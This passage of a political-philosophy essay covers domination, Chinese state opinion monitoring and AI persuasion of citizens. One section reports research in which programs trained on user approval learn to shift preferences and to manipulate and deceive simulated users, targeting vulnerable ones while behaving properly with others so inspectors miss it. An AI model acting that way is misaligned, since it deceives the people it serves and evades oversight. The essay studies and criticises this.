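Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose all the villagers have come to reject the caste system, and he now draws water without fear. Only their moral convictions protect him, and they could change their minds. But Pettit says that freedom requires independence from other people's goodwill. Simpson argues that if a kind master dominates his slave, these kind villagers must also dominate the Dalit. Since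 everyone lives among people who could join forces against them, nobody can be free from domination. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on the virtue of one's fellow citizens.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a similar objection in a 2023 book, which Pettit quotes at length. Kolodny thinks the real complaint against a master is that he ranks above us as a superior. The prince's subjects can certainly make that complaint. But Pettit replies that, on Kolodny's account, a powerful person can end this inferiority just by having the right attitude. He mentions Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards his wife Nora and regretted the power that the law gave him over her, her problem would be solved, although he would still have the power. A modest prince might escape Kolodny's criticism in the same way. (Kolodny does list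 conditions that rulers should meet, including giving citizens equal influence, but he leaves open whether that one is necessary.)

Pettit replies to Simpson that people who *might* form a hostile group are not yet a group with power over anyone. He contrasts them with the customers of a café who are all racists. If each knows that the others would back him up, they already dominate a black man who walks in, even if nobody says a word. The reformed villagers have no such understanding. Voters do act together, but only according to a few plans that the constitution provides, such as electing a parliament on a certain day. Pettit compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road but don't thereby have a plan for attacking cyclists.

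This is a good answer to the claim that everybody always dominates everybody else. It works less well for voters, because an election gives them a plan they could use to harm a minority. If 60 of the 100 citizens dislike the other 40, they can elect a council that promises to close the minority's schools.

Pettit would therefore divide power. Independent judges would enforce basic rights, which a bare majority could not remove. Any person or group could challenge the government in the courts, the media or the streets. These protections work only if enough people are willing to use and respect them. Pettit himself says that citizens must be brave enough to assert their rights, so Simpson seems right that freedom depends partly on virtue.

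Still, domination comes in degrees. The prince could change his mind about the schools and close them the same day. Under a divided government, the voters, the council and the judges would all have to turn against the 40. Those citizens would depend on other people to some extent, but they would not need any one person's permission to keep their schools.

### Why Pettit rejects Rousseau's sovereign

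Rousseau wanted to free each citizen from personal dependence, so he would have objected to even the kindest prince. Pettit counts him as a believer in freedom as non-domination. Most earlier republicans wanted a mixed constitution, in which several bodies check one another, but Rousseau rejected this and gave all lawmaking power to the assembled people.

Pettit thinks empowering a supposed general will is an exciting but unrealistic ideal. Citizens have different interests and opinions, so every law will disappoint some of them. Rousseau tells the losers that they were mistaken about their own will. Pettit thinks they can disagree with the law and still be free, as long as they had a fair share of control over how it was made and can contest it.

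He also follows the older republicans in refusing to give all power to any single body, even one made up of the people. An assembly that can make whatever laws it likes, including a law to close every newspaper, is much more dangerous than voters with a few fixed powers.

### Can software dominate people?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that replacing officials with software can make people freer, because software is not an agent with a will and so cannot dominate anybody. They give the example of police officers who may search anyone they have "reasonable suspicion" about. Because the phrase is vague, whether a person gets searched depends largely on what an officer decides. An automated system would apply the same standard to everyone.

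But the people who own or run the software can dominate others through it. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* examines food couriers and ride-hail drivers, whose companies use software to steer their work. It defines algorithmic domination as being subject to uncontrolled power when an algorithm determines how that power operates.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's automated lending system may just carry out the bankers' will. They think automated government reduces domination if the people's representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies only on considerations that everyone can accept. The prince's model fails at least the first two conditions. *Digital Domination* (2025) treats AI as a greater danger than Sparks and Jayaram do. It applies to AI the argument that republicans once made against kings and that early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft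 extended to men's power over women.

In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, de Zwart objects particularly to models that learn from examples. If the city had a written rule that the baths close when fewer than 20 people use them on a Sunday, the swimmer could count the bathers and dispute the decision. A learned model relies on statistical patterns in past data, so even the officials who use it may be unable to give her a reason she could challenge. De Zwart thinks public institutions should prefer explicit rules, especially for decisions with serious consequences, though even explicit rules may not be enough to make a government legitimate.

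### Turning the prince's model into something citizens control

Suppose the prince agrees to reform his government one step at a time. He starts by publishing the model's code and all its predictions. The citizens can now see when he has ignored a prediction, and experts can test how accurate the model is. If the model was trained on data, they may not be able to work out from the code why it predicted that people wanted the baths closed. Even if they understood the model perfectly, they would be like the slave who understands his master, knowing more about the prince's decisions but still unable to change them.

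Next he lets citizens appeal to judges whom he cannot dismiss. If a survey shows that the model was wrong about the baths, the judges can order him to reopen them. They can also stop him from leaving Nadia out of the data or building on the pasture against the model's prediction. This takes a good deal of power away from him. But the judges can only make him follow the model accurately, so they cannot help citizens who no longer want to be governed according to a model.

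The citizens need binding votes to be free. They must be able to reverse particular decisions, choose who runs the model and decide whether to keep it. The ruler must not be able to cancel these votes or ignore the results, because otherwise the citizens would be voting only with his permission. So the police and judges must follow the law even when the ruler orders them not to.

By then he is no longer a prince in any important sense, but the citizens might still like his model. Pettit does not require them to debate every decision, so they could let the model settle most questions and vote only when they thought it had made a mistake. The city might then make the same 95 decisions as before, but the citizens could correct the other five.

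## How do authoritarian governments use opinion data to claim they represent the people?

The Chinese Communist Party claims that the people of China rule through it, whereas the prince of the invented city did what most citizens wanted without claiming that they ruled. The party has governed since 1949 without letting another party compete for power. It supports its claim with a doctrine about how leaders learn what people want, and with surveys in which about nine in ten people say they are satisfied.

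### The mass line

Mao set out the doctrine before the party came to power. In *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership* (1943), he wrote that correct leadership goes "from the masses, to the masses". Leaders gather people's ideas, which he called scattered and unsystematic, and turn them into policies. They explain these policies "until the masses embrace them as their own" and test them in practice, then repeat the process in "an endless spiral".

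Suppose party workers visit 100 farming families. Some complain about rent, some about the price of salt, and some want a school. The workers conclude that the village needs a cooperative, which nobody mentioned, and hold meetings until most families agree. They can then truthfully report that the policy came from the villagers' complaints and that the villagers support it. But the workers chose how to interpret the complaints, much as the ministers did when they concluded that a man who complained about traffic wanted a road charge.

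Mao expected leaders to listen. He told them to study particular units closely and criticised those who were "fond of voicing their subjectivist ideas". A leader who followed this advice would know much more than one who issued orders from an office. Testing a policy in practice could also show that it was wrong. But if some families still object after the meetings, the leaders decide whether the policy is at fault or the families need more explanation.

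Mao also gave some people's opinions more weight than others', whereas a vote counts them equally. He divided the people in any place into the relatively active, the intermediate and the relatively backward, and told leaders to rely on the active few to win over the rest.

Rousseau's Legislator also shapes people, but he may not govern them. The party governs the people it persuades.

### Democracy without an opposition

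China's Communist Party now calls its system "whole-process people's democracy". *China: Democracy That Works* (2021), a State Council Information Office white paper published by the state news agency Xinhua, explains the idea and argues that a country is not a true democracy if its people are "awakened only to cast a vote but become dormant afterwards".

Rousseau made a similar complaint about English elections, but he wanted citizens to vote directly on laws. The Chinese government instead promises to consult people continually, through people's congresses, advisory bodies, telephone hotlines, "leaders' mailboxes" and online message boards.

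China holds elections. At the end of 2020 it had 2.62 million deputies to people's congresses, 94.5% of them at the county and township levels, where citizens elect deputies directly. But the State Council Information Office openly describes the congresses as a way for the Communist Party to place the candidates it recommends "into positions as state leaders". China's eight other parties advise the Communist Party and accept its leadership, and none is an opposition party.

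The government says this system reduces "internal friction". Rousseau also disliked factions, but he feared that one faction could outgrow the others and pass off its own opinion as the general will. A country where only one party may compete for power is close to that case.

The white paper also defends what China's constitution calls the "people's democratic dictatorship", in which the state punishes a "tiny minority" for the good of the great majority. The minority consists of people who try to subvert the state or endanger public security. Every state punishes some such people, but Chinese officials can define these offences very broadly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Chinese rules make AI companies restrict content that "harms the national image". Robespierre could call the people unanimous because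 he had excluded the royalists from them, and a government that can treat its critics as subversives can make a similar claim.

### How officials collect opinion

Chinese officials call what they monitor *yuqing*, usually translated as "public opinion". ChinaFile's *Message Control* explains that the word refers to what ordinary people express about matters relevant to their rulers. In government contracts, it implies that people's independent thoughts are a threat officials must deal with.

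Chinese officials buy much of their opinion monitoring from companies. ChinaFile examined government procurement notices from 2007 to 2020 and found that officials had come to depend on these companies because there was too much online material for their own staff to read. *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 procurement documents and a dozen interviews. News organisations sell the service too, and *How Public Opinion Monitoring Services Are Reshaping Chinese Media* (Wang, Huang and Yin) describes consulting as a new "third role" for them. A newspaper could therefore report on a factory fire and also sell the city government an analysis of the public's reaction.

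Ryan and colleagues describe the products of Eefung, a company founded in Changsha in 2010. One monitors news sites. Another monitors social networks around the clock and warns officials when a topic starts to spread. A third helps analysts write reports on public opinion, and is supposed to make them more than ten times as efficient. Officials who receive a warning may answer complaints, have posts removed, or promote the government's account of events.

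People also bring complaints to the government themselves, for example by calling a city's 12345 hotline. The sociologist Rui Hou has studied these hotlines and the monitoring industry. openDemocracy describes both as places where dissent is "channeled and neutralized". A woman who reports a broken heating system may get it repaired and then have less reason to join her neighbours in a protest. In *The booming industry of Chinese state internet control*, Hou argues that the monitoring industry turns dissent into a manageable flow of information before it can develop.

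Language models can take over more of the sorting. Ryan and colleagues found that a state-funded laboratory at Minzu University of China is developing models to analyse public opinion in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, because commercial Chinese models handle these languages poorly. The laboratory plans a "prevention and control platform" that would combine monitoring, early warning and decision-making. This information comes from the laboratory's website, so it is good evidence of what the laboratory wants to build but not of how well it works. In late November 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. According to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, the Politburo embraced using AI for this.

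Companies still need people to make political judgments. Ryan and colleagues read 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense of which news is sensitive.

### Serving people, preventing protest and claiming a mandate

A government can use the same complaints for different purposes. Suppose the 20 citizens of the invented city who start work before eight all write online that they have no bus. The transport office could read their messages and add a bus. The police could notice that three of the workers are talking about blocking a road, and visit those three at home. The ministers could point out that the other 80 citizens did not complain, and announce that the people support the government.

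Adding a bus helps the workers, whether or not anybody elected the ministers. The police visits stop the workers from putting pressure on the government. The announcement treats 80 people's silence as support, although some of them may never have thought about buses.

These purposes can also conflict. After the police visits, the other 17 workers may stop writing, so the transport office would not hear about the next problem. In a passage quoted by China Digital Times, ChinaFile argues that the authorities want to provide a minimum of responsive government while "preempting the very feedback" that would help them govern better.

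### Do officials respond?

Chinese officials answer many of the people who write to them. For *Constituency Service Under Nondemocratic Rule*, researchers sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to the "Mayor's Mailbox", which citizens can use to contact local leaders, and found it about as responsive as similar services in democracies.

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested what makes officials reply. They posted a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments in the name of an unemployed man who wanted help getting a welfare payment. They chose at random whether to add another sentence or two.

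| What the man added | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Others have the same problem, and they may act together | about 42% |
| He will report the problem to higher officials | about 40% |
| He is a loyal, long-standing party member | about 36% |

The increase for party members was small enough that it could be due to chance. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly.

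Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure from below and from above can both make officials more responsive. The evidence about pressure from below is less clear, because the man who hinted at a protest also said that other families could not get the payment. An official with no fear of protest might reply sooner to a problem that affects many people. The threat to go to higher officials did not include this information, so it is better evidence that pressure works. The study measured only replies, so it does not show whether a real family would have got the money. The study is also over ten years old, and China has since introduced a national system for online petitions.

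SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* describes a 2020 experiment with data from 24,620 large polluting plants, whose emissions the environment ministry records every hour. Volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations, either privately or on the social network Weibo. The public complaints reduced violations by 62%. Private complaints in almost the same words had much less effect, so the publicity seems to have mattered more than the information. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, the published version of the study, suggests that public complaints made regulators care less about economic growth and more about avoiding unrest.

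The researchers also paid a company to add likes and shares to half of the Weibo complaints. This made regulators nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. The pollution was real, but officials were responding partly to faked public concern. A company or a local government could buy likes in the same way to make a bad policy look popular.

Monitoring the officials themselves may not help as much as the central government hopes. For *Mechanical Responsiveness*, Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) analysed 861 online petitions in a city district of about 1.12 million people and interviewed officials and petitioners. Superiors judge the district's officials by how quickly they handle petitions, how many they answer, how often people petition again and how satisfied the petitioners are. The study found that officials sometimes solve the problem, sometimes start work on it without necessarily solving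 it, and sometimes merely reply, so a district that answered 100 petitions and solved 30 could report a response rate of 100%. Hu and colleagues argue that officials work mainly to satisfy their superiors and that people may lose faith in the system as a result.

These studies are good evidence that an unelected government can respond to people's wishes. They also suggest that it responds best when ignoring people would cause trouble, which disadvantages anyone whose complaint is private or whose group is too small to worry officials.

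### What censors leave out

Officials learn only what people can say. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors allowed much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Controls have tightened since then, and AI now does much of the censoring. But Ong's *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* describes a similar approach in 2026. Companies let some discussion continue and stop the rest, to head off "online mass incidents" before people take to the streets.

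This helps a government learn about grievances one at a time. A tenant can complain about his landlord, and an official can deal with it. But if 500 tenants cannot organise, they may never work out what they want in common, such as a limit on rent increases. The government's data would then contain 500 separate complaints and no demand for a new law.

### Why a perfect monitor can still be wrong

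The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference one does not hold, usually because of fear or social pressure. Suppose 90 of 100 citizens say they support the government, but 30 of them say so only out of fear, so real support is 60. A system that recorded every answer accurately would still report 90, and so would a synthetic public trained on those answers.

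The government can't correct for this by always subtracting 30. Suppose a year later real support has fallen to 50, but after a wave of arrests 45 of the other 50 citizens pretend to be supporters. The monitor now shows 95, up five even though real support has fallen by ten, so the ministers may think the arrests made them more popular.

Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments in Europe collapsed so suddenly. People who hide their opinions from the government also hide them from one another, so each may think they are almost alone. When a few speak out safely, others discover how many agree with them, and a government that seemed to have nearly everyone's support can lose that apparent support within weeks.

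Researchers try to avoid the problem with list experiments. They show one group of people three harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, they agree with. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the leader". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that 70% support the leader. Nobody can tell what most individuals think of him. Deafening noise gave the same kind of protection to the Roman senators who cursed Vitellius.

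Truex (2025) reviews these studies in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*. In one, by Carter, Carter and Schick, about 95% of respondents supported Xi Jinping, China's leader, when asked directly, but the list experiment put his support at only 65% to 70%. Another, by Robinson and Tannenberg, found that about a quarter of respondents censored themselves. Other studies have found a much smaller gap or none.

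The list experiments may overestimate or underestimate support. Most of them used online samples, which contain too many young, urban and educated people. Some respondents may still worry that the government can see their answers, which would make the estimate too high. Others may lose count when the list is longer, which would make it too low.

People also give the approved answer for reasons other than fear. The economist Yasheng Huang, whom Truex quotes, warns that some Chinese respondents treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

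Truex concludes that the party has broad support, though not the near-unanimous support it often claims. This seems right, since many people have grown much richer under its rule, and Truex notes that those whose own incomes have risen tend to support it more. A ruler can also be popular even when some people falsify their views in surveys. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used a list experiment to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, compared with about 87% when people were asked directly.

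Surveys may also miss the people with the most to fear. Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime in a survey. Refusals are more common among women, rural people and the less educated. He has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. The state is nonetheless paying for language models to monitor what these two groups say.

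### Does behaviour reveal more than speech?

When people are afraid to say what they think, a government can still use traffic and pollution records to answer practical questions, but it can learn very little from them about who should govern. Few people would drive across a city every morning just to please the authorities, so traffic records can show where a bus is needed. Pollution data are even more reliable, since the amount of smoke in the air does not depend on what people are afraid to say.

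People can fake political behaviour as well as opinions. A shopkeeper may hang up a flag because an inspector is coming. A student who stays away from a protest may be content with the government or afraid of the police, and a camera would record the same thing in both cases. If officials started to treat an innocent habit, such as reading foreign news, as a sign of disloyalty, people who found out would have a reason to give up the habit or hide it.

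Online behaviour also depends on what platforms show people. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese platforms push politically risky posts down and promote those that match the official line, which makes the official view look more popular than it is. If a million people see a post praising a new dam and only 200 see one criticising it, counting likes will not show which post people prefer.

Secretly collected data might better show what people think, since a private message to a sister probably reveals more than an answer to a pollster, as long as the sender believes that nobody else will read it. But a ruler who published such messages as evidence would alert citizens to the surveillance and give them reason to be more careful. If he kept the messages secret, citizens would have to take his word for what they had said in private.

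### From satisfaction to a mandate

In the white paper, the Chinese government writes that public satisfaction has stayed above 90% for many years, and calls this "unequivocal evidence" that its democracy works. Harvard's Ash Center ran one well-known series of surveys, questioning more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* reports that the Center found people generally happier with their government than before, but gives several reasons why such figures may not reflect how well the government performs.

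Even if the 90% figure is accurate and every answer is sincere, these citizens have said only that they are satisfied with how the government treats them, not that it may govern without asking them. A tenant can be satisfied with her landlord and still want to be able to move. To find out whether satisfied citizens would also choose the party, the government would have to let rival candidates campaign and let citizens vote for them.

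Critics of the party can make the same mistake. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, said that the party feared "the Chinese people's honest opinions more than any foe". He may have been right about the fear, but a list experiment that finds hidden opposition does not show what the opponents want instead. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42% of respondents opposed the current system, and about half of those opponents rejected multi-party democracy too. An American politician who claims that the Chinese people secretly want American institutions would, as far as anyone can tell, be wrong about many of them.

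## Does shaping what people believe strengthen a ruler's claim to know their will?

A citizen who praises the government out of fear still knows what she really thinks, and may tell her sister. If the government has changed her mind instead, her praise is sincere, and even a secret ballot would not reveal a different opinion.

Suppose 38 of the invented city's 100 citizens support the road charge. The ministers use software to write messages tailored to each citizen, and send them out. They threaten nobody. A month later they ask everyone again, and 60 support the charge. The ministers announce that the people want it, and this time they can cite a majority.

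One argument about such cases is that if propaganda has corrupted people's opinions, their votes no longer show what they want, so somebody has to say what they would want without it. The opposing argument is that a ruler who corrupted those opinions has destroyed the evidence of what people wanted, and cannot then claim to know it.

### When votes stop being good evidence

The jury theorem shows how badly a single false report can damage a vote. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if they all see the same false report and it misleads a fifth of those who would have judged correctly, each voter's chance of being right falls to 44%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Their mistakes do not cancel out because the report pushes them all toward the same wrong answer.

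In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that in ordinary politics the people's will is largely "manufactured", by methods much like those of commercial advertising. But he thought advertising had limits, since a picture of a pretty girl won't keep people buying a bad cigarette for ever. Voters can't try out a policy as easily as smokers can try a cigarette.

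Schumpeter did not conclude that anyone should rule in the name of an unmanufactured will. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) reprints his remark that the will of the majority is not the will of "the people", which he called a "mosaic". He defined democracy as a method by which leaders compete for votes. On this view, it is normal for leaders to shape opinion as long as their rivals can too. This gives nobody a reason to claim knowledge of a hidden popular will, but voters have little protection if all the competitors lie.

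The philosopher Herbert Marcuse was less willing to accept manufactured wishes. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that rich industrial societies give people "false needs", which serve the interests of those who dominate them. He thought a need could be false even if people enjoyed satisfying it, and his examples included the need to consume as advertisements suggest. Nadia's attachment to her car might be a false need in this sense.

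Marcuse said that only individuals can finally decide which of their needs are true, but that their answers are not their own while others indoctrinate them. He also denied that any tribunal could rightly decide for them. This leaves nobody to decide while the indoctrination lasts. Marcuse saw this difficulty and asked how people under such effective domination could create the conditions of their own freedom.

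In "Repressive Tolerance" (1965), Marcuse came closer to letting some people judge for others. He proposed withdrawing free speech and assembly from certain movements, mainly on the right, and thought that anyone who had learned to think rationally and autonomously could identify them. In a 1968 postscript he denied wanting an elite to rule. But someone would have to silence those movements, and a party could easily decide that its own members were the ones who thought rationally and autonomously.

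Opposition movements often have good reason to say that propaganda has corrupted a vote. Suppose a president controls every television station, jails his rivals and wins 80% of the vote. The opposition can fairly say that the result does not show what voters would have chosen if they had heard from anyone else. But it cannot conclude that voters really want the opposition, because with free television the president might have lost or might still have won with 55%.

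The complaint therefore supports a demand for free television and another election. Babeuf's followers went much further when they decided that a corrupted people needed a revolutionary authority first. A movement may have to act before anyone can vote freely, for instance by calling a strike against censorship. It can defend the strike by saying that people have a right to hear both sides, whatever they would then decide. If the movement wins, takes over the television stations and postpones the election, it has no better claim to speak for the voters than the president had.

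### The ruler who did the persuading

If the ministers won over 22 citizens by deceiving them, they cannot count those citizens as willing supporters. They also cannot claim to know what the 22 would otherwise have thought, because the deception removed the evidence. A tenant who burns the only copy of his lease likewise cannot expect a court to trust his memory of its terms.

This argument seems too broad, since every government that runs schools, publishes statistics or campaigns for re-election influences what people think. But if the ministers dismiss the original 62 objections because car advertisements shaped them, they must be equally suspicious of the 60 supporters whose views they shaped themselves.

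Now suppose honest new councillors replace the ministers. They deceived nobody, but they know no more than the ministers did about what the citizens would have thought without the messages. The two arguments are therefore compatible up to a point, because deception can make a vote worthless as evidence, as in the first argument, without giving anyone better evidence.

Berlin had a further objection to shaping people's wishes. If liberty meant only being able to do what one wishes, he wrote, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could liberate people by conditioning them to want the life he had invented for them. They would feel free, but Berlin called the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". He drew on Kant's view that choices have value because people make them freely. On this view, anyone who deceives or conditions people, even for their own benefit, treats them as material to be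 shaped. If a ruler conditions his subjects to agree with him, their opinions repeat his own, and their agreement therefore lacks the value of a free choice.

Rousseau's Legislator needed a generation or more to form a people. A ruler with a model of his citizens could work much faster. He predicts what they want, sends messages to change it, measures their wishes again, feeds the new answers into the model, and repeats. In the city's first round, support for the charge rises from 38 to 60. The second round starts from 60, and in the ministers' records the government now appears to be following public opinion.

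The model may also become more accurate with each round, because it is easier to predict people's answers after telling them what to think. So a high accuracy score cannot show whether the ruler is following citizens' views or shaping them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve its users' wishes while shaping those wishes towards its own ends.

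A ruler may prefer a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which persuasion becomes cheap enough for elites to choose, in effect, what the public wants. The elites are unsure which policies they will favour later, and the model predicts that cheaper persuasion leads to a more divided public, because such a public is easier to swing either way. In the city, if citizens are split 50 to 50 on the charge, the ministers need to persuade only one person to get a majority for either side. If 90 oppose it, they need to persuade 41 to get a majority in favour.

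### Software that changes the wishes it serves

A program can shape what people believe without anyone planning it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that a program can have an incentive to change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In their example, a program decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He hates the first one, which scores -100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores 100. After three rounds the total is 100, compared with zero for leaving him alone. A program that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

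A ministry could create the same incentive by training software to maximise satisfaction with its policies, because persuading 22 people to like a charge may be easier than designing a better one.

Other ways of scoring the program have their own problems. If it follows Bob's original wishes, it may resist changes of mind that he has good reasons for. If only his final wishes count, it can manipulate him without penalty along the way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious, sometimes allowing the program to do nothing. One rule uses whichever preferences the designer considers correct. Like a ruler who claims to know the people's true will, the designer then has to decide which of Bob's possible selves should count.

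Experiments with simulated people provide some evidence for these incentives. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a program that chooses what users see online. When trained to keep users engaged over a long period, the program pushed different users' preferences towards the same point. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with the others. In the city that would be two people, and an inspector checking a few conversations could easily miss them.

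A possible remedy is to compare people's preferences with what they would have been without the software. The 2022 study estimates the latter by simulating users who see randomly chosen content, and penalises programs that shift users' preferences far from that estimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total change in preferences and the change in any single step.

The ministers could make a similar comparison by sending their messages to 50 citizens chosen at random. If support rose from 19 to 30 in that group and stayed at 19 among the other 50, that would be good evidence that the messages caused the rise. But limits on the size and speed of changes in opinion are a poor test of manipulation. A false rumour could stay within the limits if it spread slowly enough, and a true warning about poisoned water would exceed them if it changed everyone's mind in a morning,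 as it should.

### How far AI can change people's minds

Experiments show that conversations with AI can change political opinions considerably, at least for a while. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

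In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move participants 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed 26.5 points.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The ministers' messages might therefore have worked almost as well without personalisation. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion much more than tailoring did, but about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

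A study in *Nature* the same year tested chatbots during election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved people by a couple of points out of 100, which is more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement. Polskie Radio reports that the effect in Canada was almost three times as large, but fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts and figures. In all three countries studied, the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

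Few human persuaders could match these systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. A ruler might now be able to use software for persuasion that once required thousands of skilled campaigners.

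AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If the number of new supporters in the city fell in the same proportion, only about three of the 22 would remain, for a total of 41 supporters. So ministers who wanted a majority could get one by asking before the effect faded.

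### What the experiments leave out

In most of these studies, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The 3,160 participants, all American voters, used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

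The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, almost as much as the ministers' messages moved support for the road charge. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved that support for the payment by one point, which could have been chance. A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected an effect of hidden persuasion, but it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

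Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across the subject. Those who did hear the arguments, which were brief remarks in conversations about something else, were not much more persuaded. Users in the group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

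This is good evidence that a company could not easily win a country over by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, although even one point could decide a close election. It is weaker evidence about a government, which could put its message into every school, close rival newspapers and continue for decades. None of these experiments tested such a campaign, and participants could still hear the other side afterwards. More capable models may also persuade better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that persuasion rises by about 1.8 points with every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, but says there is limited evidence about how large such effects will become.

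### Did the 22 citizens learn something?

The ministers' records show the same change from 38 to 60 whether the 22 citizens learned something or were tricked. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their examples, where a different story about the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable. To tell the difference, the city has to look at how the citizens changed their minds.

The city could start by checking whether the messages were true. Suppose they all said that the charge would cut fumes by a fifth, which the city's engineer confirms, but Nadia's also falsely said that her children's school would close without the charge. The city then learns little from her change of mind. True messages can also mislead by leaving things out. A parent who reads only about children's lungs will not learn that the charge costs a cleaner an hour's wages a day.

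The cleaner could tell him if she knew what he had been reading, but she cannot answer claims in private messages she has not seen. The ministers would therefore have to publish every version. Citizens need rivals like her because they are bad at spotting falsehoods on their own. In the debating study, people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

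The ministers should also say who wrote the messages and how they chose them. If a message stops working once people know its purpose, it probably did not give them a good reason to agree. But this test is imperfect. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded them, sometimes with false claims. People may also reject sound arguments because they distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for views that academic economists share and was told not to invent evidence, but it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Teaching people about AI before they read the messages may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a little teaching offers some protection.

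Finally, the city could publish the messages, the method and the replies, then ask again six months later. If support fell back to 41, the ministers could no longer say that most people wanted the charge. The drop would not prove that they had tricked anyone, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. If 52 still supported the charge, that would be much better evidence than the original 60, but only if opponents had been free to campaign throughout, because a lie can last for generations if nobody is allowed to contradict it. The ministers could then put the charge to a vote with a fair chance of winning, and would not need to claim to know what anyone truly wanted.
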